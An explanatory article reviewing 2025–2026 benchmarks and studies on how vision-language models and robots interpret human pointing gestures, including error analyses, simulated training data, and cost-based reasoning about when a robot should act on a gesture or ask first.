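Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, built EgoPointVQA from short videos in which twenty people wearing Meta Ray-Ban glasses pointed at things in their homes, offices and streets. The test has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 of these videos. They ask what the object is, what colour it is, where it is, what it is for, how many others like it are in view, or in what order the person pointed at several objects. Five people averaged 95.9%. Among models without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored highest at 67.5%, and GPT-5 scored 62.6%. GPT-5 was the best of all the models at naming a single object (75.6%), but it did much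 worse on the order of several gestures (53.6%) and on counting (50.0%).

*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Ground, a dataset of 15,338 images, about two-fifths of them real photographs and the rest composed or generated by computer. The model gets an image, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "that boy", and must draw a box around the target. On the real photographs, people's boxes overlapped the true box by more than half in 91.8% of cases. The best model without special help, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 70.1%. In a second task, models answered questions about the target, and the best got 54.4% right, compared with 87.7% for people.

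In EgoPoint-Bench, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, combine 10,567 questions about simulated scenes with 1,162 about real ones, which eight volunteers recorded in places such as shops, flats, streets and zoos. The questions cover five abilities:

- recognising the object and its basic attributes
- judging its function or state
- understanding where it is in relation to other things
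- reading text on it
- coping with trick questions, such as ones about a part that the object doesn't have.

| Benchmark | Date | What the model produces | Best model without special training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPointVQA | March 2026 | An answer about a video | Qwen3-VL-32B, 67.5% | 95.9% |
| EgoPoint-Ground, real photographs | March 2026 | A box around the target | Qwen3-VL-8B, 70.1% | 91.8% |
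| EgoPoint-Bench | April 2026 | An answer about an image | Gemini 3 Flash, 62.7% | 95.9% |

Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Guessing would score about 26% on EgoPointVQA and 30% on EgoPoint-Bench. The newest models tested, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, so these figures may understate what models can do by October 2026.

### The white jacket and the brown one

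An example from Li, Gao and colleagues shows why the task is hard. A photograph taken through a person's glasses shows a white jacket and a brown one. She points at the white jacket and asks about it, but in the picture her finger appears closer to the brown one. To answer correctly, a model has to follow the direction of her finger past the brown jacket to the white one. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B both consistently got it wrong.

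Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the misleading picture to perspective. The camera's position may also contribute, because people aim by lining up their fingertip with the target by eye. Suppose the camera is 5 cm to one side of her eye, her fingertip is 0.7 m away and the jacket is 3 m away. In the picture, her fingertip will line up with a spot 0.05 × (3/0.7 − 1) = 0.16 m to the side of where she is aiming, which could easily be on the next jacket along.

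Li, Gao and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from the same two models. In most of them, the model either chose something just beside the finger, as with the jackets, or ignored the gesture and chose something that stood out. Less often, the model found the right object but answered wrongly about it.

Choi and colleagues describe similar mistakes. One model answered about a nearby blue shirt instead of the object the person pointed at. In another video, a person pointed at two black pots, and both GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the pots were different colours. Models also confused the order of gestures, for example by naming the second object when asked about the first.

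### How much do models use the hand?

A model can sometimes pick the right object without following the finger, because people tend to face what they point at and the target is often near the middle of the picture. Choi and colleagues tested this with a model they had trained to interpret hands (described below), removing the hand from their videos and leaving everything else unchanged. The model's accuracy at naming the object fell from 75.0% to 41.7%, and its accuracy on questions about the order of gestures fell from 66.1% to 21.4%, which is close to guessing.

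Seeing the hand clearly helped the model, but without it the model still named the object twice as often as it would have by guessing. About two-fifths of its advantage over guessing therefore didn't depend on the gesture. The wording of the questions doesn't explain this, since a text-only model scored slightly below chance on the same kind of question.

The movement of the hand may matter as well as its final position. Choi and colleagues gave two untrained models only the frame that showed each gesture most clearly, instead of 32 frames spread over the video. The models became 3 to 5 percentage points worse at naming the object, but better at answering questions about colour and other attributes.

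Li, Liu and colleagues compared how much models gained from words and from information about the hand. Their published gains imply that Qwen3-VL-8B drew a box around the right object 56.1% of the time without either. Adding the hand's location raised this to 59.5%, while adding a vague phrase instead raised it to 64.8%. People did about equally well with the hand information (91.6%) and the phrase (92.6%).

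They conclude that models cannot identify what a finger is pointing at without help from language. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the hand was visible in the picture in every condition and only its coordinates were added or withheld. The phrase could also be quite informative, since nearly half the targets in the dataset are people and "that boy" rules out many other candidates. Still, a model that followed pointing well would have needed the phrase much less.

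Two older models designed to link words to places in images, Ferret-7B and GroundingGPT, did poorly on the real photographs. Given both the phrase and the position of the hand, they found the target 20.3% and 25.9% of the time, respectively. These scores fit the view that learning to locate described objects doesn't teach a model to follow a pointing finger, though both models are also weaker than newer ones in other ways.

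Models seem to read pointing better when they follow the finger in explicit steps. Li, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL judge the direction of the hand, extend a line from it, list the objects on that line and choose the one that best fitted the accompanying phrase. This raised the score on real photographs from 70.1% to 81.8% without further training. When the model had the hand's position but no phrase, the method scored 63.9%, just 2.7 points above the best ordinary model, so the method still depended heavily on the phrase.

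### Practising on simulated hands

Real recordings of pointing are slow to collect and label, so researchers also generate images by computer. For EgoPoint-Bench, a program puts a virtual person in a 3D room, turns the camera towards an object and rotates a virtual hand until its index finger points there. It discards the image if anything blocks the line from the fingertip to the object. The target in each image is therefore known exactly. The program uses 42 virtual hands, which vary in skin tone, sleeve and whether they are left or right.

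Li, Gao and colleagues gave eight open models further training (fine-tuning) on these simulated images alone, then tested them on new simulated images and real ones. The table shows the percentage correct for four of them and, for comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, which they did not fine-tune.

| Model | Simulated, before | Simulated, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 81.4 | 58.1 | 72.0 |
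| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3 | 82.2 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 50.0 | 78.6 | 58.6 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8 | 73.2 | 47.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | – | 72.0 | – |

Training on simulated images also improves scores on real ones, but in most cases by less than half as much. Across the eight models, scores rose by 22 to 33 points on simulated images and by 5 to 14 on real ones. The best fine-tuned model only matched Gemini 3 Pro on real images. Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller because real people's pointing and surroundings are more complicated than the simulation.

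Some of the gain on real images also has little to do with working out what a finger is pointing at. InternVL3.5-8B improved from 50.8% to 90.0% on the trick questions, but only from 50.1% to 50.6% on recognising the object and its basic attributes. A model can learn to reject false premises without getting better at finding the target. Qwen3-VL-8B's results are more encouraging, with basic recognition improving from 47.8% to 60.4%.

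The simulation may partly explain the limited transfer. It aims the finger like an arrow from a hand low in the picture, whereas people line up the fingertip with the target by eye. It also turns the camera towards the target and then shifts it only slightly, so the target is usually near the centre. A model could learn to favour the centre, which would also help with real images. Testing the fine-tuned models with the hand removed, as Choi and colleagues did, would show how much they rely on the target being near the centre.

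Choi and colleagues trained their model on both kinds of video and also gave it separate information about the hand. Existing software estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame. A small network turns these 63 coordinates into a single token, a unit of input that the language model processes alongside the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy at naming the object from 66.1% to 68.5%, and adding the hand tokens raised it to 75.0%. With an arrow drawn from the fingertip on the video, accuracy was only 70.2%.

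With the hand tokens, training on 100 real videos alone gave 67.3%, training on 4,000 simulated ones alone gave 69.0%, and training on both gave 75.0%. The percentages imply that there were 168 questions of this kind, so the real videos alone added two correct answers, the simulated ones alone added five, and both together added fifteen. Real and simulated videos seem to complement each other, though a test this small can't measure the effect precisely.

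A larger version of the model, based on InternVL3-14B, averaged 68.1% over all six kinds of question. That is the highest score on the benchmark, but only 0.6 points above Qwen3-VL-32B, which had no special training. The system still fails when the hand is blurred or partly hidden, or when a quick turn of the head takes the target out of view.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PointVG-R*, trained a model to box the hand, mark the base and tip of the finger, draw a line through them, and then box the target. The model learned these steps from worked examples, then practised with rewards for accurate results. In June 2026 it boxed the target correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people and 49.8% for the best model not trained for the task. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same starting model reached 63.6%.

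The model was trained and tested on images from the same collection, which builds on EgoPoint-Ground. Its result makes the problem look nearly solved, but can't show how well the model would do with new kinds of scene or with people who point differently.

It is also hard to tell how much the drawn line contributes. Rewarding the model only for the final box gave 79.2%, and adding a reward for finding the hand gave 83.3%. A further reward for drawing the finger and line accurately added only 0.3 points, although it helped more under a stricter standard for the box. All three versions had already learned to draw the line from the worked examples, so a fair test would also need a version that had never learned to. Working through the steps also takes time, which could be a problem for someone waiting for an answer from her glasses.

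### What the tests leave out

All three benchmarks show the model nearly the same view the signaller has. People also judge pointing most easily from that viewpoint, which partly explains their near-perfect scores. A robot across a workbench from the signaller would see the arm from the front and have a harder task.

The gestures are also unusually clear. Choi and colleagues asked people to hold out an index finger for at least two seconds. Li, Zhong and colleagues included 1,052 images with no pointing hand to train their model not to detect pointing where there was none, but a harder test would include hands reaching for a cup or resting on a table. A camera on a Yupno speaker's glasses would miss a nose-point, since it can't see her face.

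A high score for first-person pointing is not evidence that a model can understand mime or conventional gestures, which require different abilities. When someone mimes drinking, there is no glass, so the model would have to recognise the action from the movement alone. A police officer's raised palm means "stop" by convention, and a model in a car would also have to work out which driver the officer was addressing.

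Most of the questions are about which object someone means or what it is like. EgoPointVQA's questions about function come closest to testing whether a model understands why someone is pointing. GPT-5 did best on these, with 77.8%, but guessing would score 50%. In all three benchmarks, the accompanying words or instructions also make clear what the model should do. If the woman with the smart glasses pointed at a jar in silence, a model would have to work out whether she wanted to know what was in it, add it to her shopping list or have someone put it back.

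The model also can't influence the exchange, because it gives one answer to a finished recording or a single image and gets no reaction from the person. Li, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their short questions differ from real conversations, which take several turns. A person who got an answer about the brown jacket would probably step closer and point again. A model that made good use of this second attempt could be more helpful than one that did slightly better on the first, but these benchmarks test only the first.

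## When should a machine act on a gesture, and when should it ask?

A mechanic points towards a bench where a wrench and a hammer lie close together. A robot calculates from her gesture that there is a 70% chance she wants the wrench. It can fetch the wrench straight away or ask her first.

Suppose the right tool is worth 10 points, the wrong one costs 10, and a question that settles the matter costs 1. Fetching the wrench is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Asking and then fetching the right tool is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot should ask. It should act without asking only if it is more than 95% sure. In general:

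certainty needed to act = 1 − cost of asking ÷ (value of the right tool + cost of the wrong one)

| Situation | Cost of the wrong tool | Cost of asking | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 1 | 95% |
| The wrong tool could injure someone | 100 | 1 | 99.1% |
| Questions annoy her | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| Both | 100 | 4 | 96.4% |

Asking is worth less when the robot may misunderstand the answer. If it mishears one answer in 20, the value of asking falls from 9 to 8, and the confidence it needs to act without asking drops from 95% to 90%.

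The robot could also look again from a better angle, which doesn't interrupt the mechanic. Suppose looking again subtracts 0.5 points and resolves the ambiguity 60% of the time. Looking first, and asking only if the robot is still unsure, has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 − 0.5 = 9.1, slightly more than asking at once. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot that moves its camera to find missing evidence, which also gives it a better basis for any question it still needs to ask.

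Sometimes a gesture is clear enough for a robot to act on without asking. In *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a simple geometric model located targets on a table to within about 3 cm on average when people pointed with their dominant hand, and to within about 6.5 cm when they used the other. A robot with that accuracy would seldom need to ask which tool someone meant if the tools were 30 cm apart, but it might need to ask about neighbouring screws.

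### A robot that asks only when it is unsure

In 2017, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues in Stefanie Tellex's group at Brown University programmed a Baxter robot to decide whether to act on a gesture or ask about it. *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* describes how the robot used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to combine a person's words with the line from her head to her wrist. The robot could wait, choose an item, or hover its gripper over one and ask, "This one?"

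The robot earned 10 points for the right item and lost 12.5 for the wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting. The researchers based the penalties on how many seconds each action took, then adjusted them using simulations and a pilot study. By the formula above, a question that settled the matter would be worth asking only if the robot was less than 73% sure. The robot's actual threshold could differ because it planned two steps ahead, but the calculation shows that the slower a question is, the less sure the robot needs to be before acting.

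Sixteen people each asked the robot for items 54 times. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Half the participants saw the items spread 45 cm apart, and the other half stood farther away and saw matching items side by side, 15 cm apart. The robot used each of three policies in a third of the trials: never asking a question, always asking at least one, or asking when the POMDP favoured it.

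When the items were close together, asking selectively was 11.1% more accurate than never asking and about a second faster than always asking. When the items were spread out, all three policies were over 97% accurate, and asking selectively was 3.3 seconds faster than always asking.

Whitney and colleagues also describe the selective policy as 2.1% more accurate overall than always asking, but that claim is weaker because accuracy didn't differ significantly in either layout. Their explanation is still plausible, since every extra question risked another transcription error, such as "hand" for "yes".

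The robot could also infer more from an answer than its literal meaning. If someone asked for a marker and said no when the robot hovered over one of two markers, the robot inferred that she wanted the other. *INVIGORATE* (2021) gave a robot a similar choice between asking and grasping in a cluttered pile, where it might have to move other objects first.

### Searching with words and gestures

Brown's newer robot has to work out both which object the person wants and where it is. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot can move, look, or declare that it has found the object, so it can get a better view before declaring, but it can't ask a question.

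The program scores each possible location on how well it fits the camera's view, the person's words and her gesture. It then weights the three scores and multiplies them. The gesture's score is exp(−θ²/2σ²), where θ is the angle between the pointing direction and the location, and σ sets how much error the model allows. With a σ of 15°, an object 10° off the line scores 0.80 and one 30° off scores 0.14. If the other evidence fits both equally well and the gesture has a weight of 1, the first object is about six times as likely to be the target.

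The model of pointing drew on *Find it like a dog* (Pelgrim, He and colleagues, 2024), a study in which six dog owners were asked to hide a treat under one of four cups and then point it out to their dogs however they liked. Across 72 trials, lines drawn to the owner's wrist from the eye, nose, shoulder and elbow identified the cup with accuracy scores of 92% to 97%. The direction of the owner's gaze scored only 52%, perhaps because many owners looked at the cup first and then back at the dog as they raised an arm.

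No single arm or head line was clearly best, and He and colleagues averaged the directions of three lines, which run to the wrist from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow. On the YouRefIt photographs, this average was off by 14.4°, compared with 17.0° for the shoulder line and 24.4° for the eye line.

The eye line was probably inaccurate because it ran through the wrist instead of the fingertip. In the earlier light-switch example, if the wrist is 18 cm behind the fingertip, a line from the eye through the wrist points about 6° too low, and the line of the arm points about 15° too high. Averaging the two lines cancels some of this error.

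News coverage exaggerated the dogs' role. Neuroscience News' *Dog-Inspired Robot* says the robot looks at a person's eyes, elbow and wrist "just like a dog does". But the study measured how the owners' bodies lined up with the cups, not which body parts the dogs used, and the dogs chose the right cup first only 37% of the time.

He and colleagues tested the full system in simulated grids of up to 20 × 20 squares, in five settings, with ten trials per condition.

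| What the robot received | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Words and gesture | 88.8% | 77 |
| Words only | 71.0% | 96 |
| Gesture only | 61.8% | 123 |
| No instruction | 48.2% | 162 |
| Wrong gesture | 17.0% | 91 |
| Wrong words | 9.3% | 96 |
| Conflicting words and gesture | 2.4% | 59 |

The paper's success rate of nearly 90% in finding the correct object comes from simulations, although Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* (2026) attributes it to a real robot in laboratory experiments. The researchers also showed a real robot, Spot, carrying out a search, but they describe this as a qualitative test and give no success rate.

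A wrong gesture made the robot perform much worse than no instruction at all, and conflicting signals led to the shortest searches and the most mistakes. The model assumes that people point roughly at what they want, so it cannot discount a gesture that the camera has misread. Designers could add a small probability that the gesture is wrong, and could have the robot ask a question when the words and the gesture disagree.

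### Working out "this" and "that"

A language model can use a request to narrow down what someone might be pointing at. For example, "Can you give me that so I can listen to the song?" suggests headphones even if the finger is nearer to a pen. *Resolving Ambiguity in Pointing Gestures Using Contextual Reasoning from Large Language Models* (Yeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with ten people and 19 objects, several of them near-duplicates.

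The system extends the line of the forearm into a cylinder and gives more weight to objects near the cylinder's centre. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, separately weights the objects using only the request. If any objects receive both weights, the system adds the two and chooses the object with the highest total. Otherwise, it chooses the object the language model weighted highest.

Across 3,500 requests, pointing alone identified the right object 12.9% of the time, the language model alone 20.6%, and the two together 32.8%. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. Some requests, such as "Bring that over", didn't describe the object, and the language model could not distinguish one laptop from another.

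With the payoffs from the wrench example, a robot that was 33% sure would lose 3.4 points on average by acting, so it should nearly always ask. But Yeon and colleagues designed the system to name an object every time, with no option to answer "Unknown". The totals also only rank the objects and don't show how likely the top choice is to be right. To use a threshold sensibly, a system needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that when it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time.

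Other systems use the gesture to rewrite the request. CREATE's *GazePointAR makes sense of spoken questions* describes a headset assistant that replaces "this" with a description of the item the user is looking or pointing at, then sends the question to a language model. If the assistant describes the wrong item, the question may contain no sign of the error.

In *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), a household robot could ask one question. It combined the user's pointing and words with a map of 114 objects to shortlist five, and GPT-4o then either chose one or asked for more information. A person standing where the robot stood also interpreted the same 90 requests.

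| | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 36% | 53% | 86% | 98% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

With the payoffs from the wrench example, letting the robot ask would add about 3.6 points per request before subtracting any penalty for asking. Questions that always resolved the ambiguity would add about 12.9. One problem was that GPT-4o repeatedly asked what the object was for, which often didn't help. Another was that when the robot couldn't ask, its shortlist left out the right object 29% of the time, so asking the person to choose from it would not have been enough in those cases.

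A good question divides the remaining candidates. With eight equally likely objects, three questions that each rule out half of those left always identify the target, while asking "This one?" about each in turn takes more than four questions on average. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) describes a method that chooses a visual feature, such as colour, that splits the candidates efficiently and is easy for a person to answer about.

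### Was the movement meant for the robot?

People move their arms constantly, so a robot first has to decide whether a movement is a request. Suppose a mechanic points 5 times in an hour and makes 200 other arm movements. A detector that recognises 95% of her points and mistakes 5% of her other movements for points will report about 5 real requests and 10 false ones, so only about a third of its reports will be correct.

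The robot can respond to a movement that meant nothing, or miss a real signal. If it can't ask, it should respond when:

probability that the signal is real > cost of a false response ÷ (cost of a false response + cost of a miss)

The costs below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Possible signal | Cost of a false response | Cost of a miss | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
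| At home, someone points at a cup | She gets a cup she didn't want (1) | She has to ask again (1) | 50% |
| In a workshop, someone reaches out for a tool | A robot arm swings towards her unexpectedly (20) | She waits a few seconds (2) | 91% |
| In a workshop, someone raises a hand to stop the robot | The robot pauses (1) | It injures her (100) | 1% |
| On a road, an officer signals a car to stop | The car brakes needlessly (10) | It enters a busy junction (1,000) | 1% |
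| On a road, an officer waves a car on | It enters a busy junction (1,000) | It waits (1) | 99.9% |

How confident a machine must be before acting on a gesture depends more on the requested action than on where the machine works. A car that used the same confidence threshold for "stop" and "go" would risk driving off on a misread gesture if the threshold were low, or ignoring a real signal to stop if it were high.

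Current filters for telling pointing from other movements are fairly crude. Whitney and colleagues assumed that someone wasn't pointing if her arm was aimed more than 0.3 radians (17°) away from every item. Yeon and colleagues counted a gesture as a point once the same object had been a candidate for three frames in a row, which takes only a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second. Their participants pointed on instruction, so the experiment didn't show how often ordinary movements would trigger the system.

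*Learning to Assist* (2026) tested a robot holding an object beside a partner who wanted nothing and stood idle for five minutes at a time. The robot sometimes handed the object over anyway, generally more often when it made a longer series of movements before checking the scene again. Steering it back towards positions where it should wait greatly reduced these unwanted handovers.

A late response can be as bad as no response. In *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a robot took 5.3 seconds on average to respond correctly to people's actions, and about 10 seconds when they pushed, pulled or squeezed. *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in manufacturing, machines recognise fixed hand poses more reliably than moving gestures. A fixed pose therefore suits an emergency stop, provided everyone nearby has learned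 it.

### Do people notice mistakes and correct them?

If people reliably corrected a robot's mistakes, it could ask fewer questions. Suppose the mechanic can stop the robot when it reaches for the wrong tool, which loses 3 points but still gets her the right one. If she catches every mistake, acting at 70% certainty is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, slightly more than the 9 points from asking. If she catches only half, acting is worth 6.55. Acting is better only if she catches more than about 98% of mistakes.

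The 2017 Brown study suggests that people can easily miss a robot's confusion. When the robot couldn't ask questions and wasn't sure what someone wanted, it waited for more information. People didn't immediately realise it was waiting, and the interaction stalled. Six of the 16 participants also left wrongly believing that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". Whitney and colleagues suspect that its questions made it seem more capable, since they often let it recover after such a phrase.

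However, each trial ended when the robot announced its choice, so nobody could correct a wrong one. The other fetching experiments also scored the robot's final choice without measuring corrections. A better test would let people interrupt the robot, and would record how many errors they caught and how long each correction took.

Tellex told Digital Trends that getting a robot from 90% accuracy to 99.9% is very hard, and her group concentrated on helping robots catch and correct their mistakes. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) studies one approach, using people's reactions to alert the robot to an error. This may help when someone looks startled but says nothing, but not when the person hasn't noticed the error.

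People can also correct a robot by pushing it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a robot that uses inverse planning to infer from a push what the person wants. If she presses its arm down while it carries a cup, for example, the robot might infer that she wants the cup nearer the table and keep it low for the rest of the trip. A robot that treated the push as a random disturbance would return to its old path. But if she had only bumped into the arm, the robot using inverse planning would learn a preference she doesn't have.
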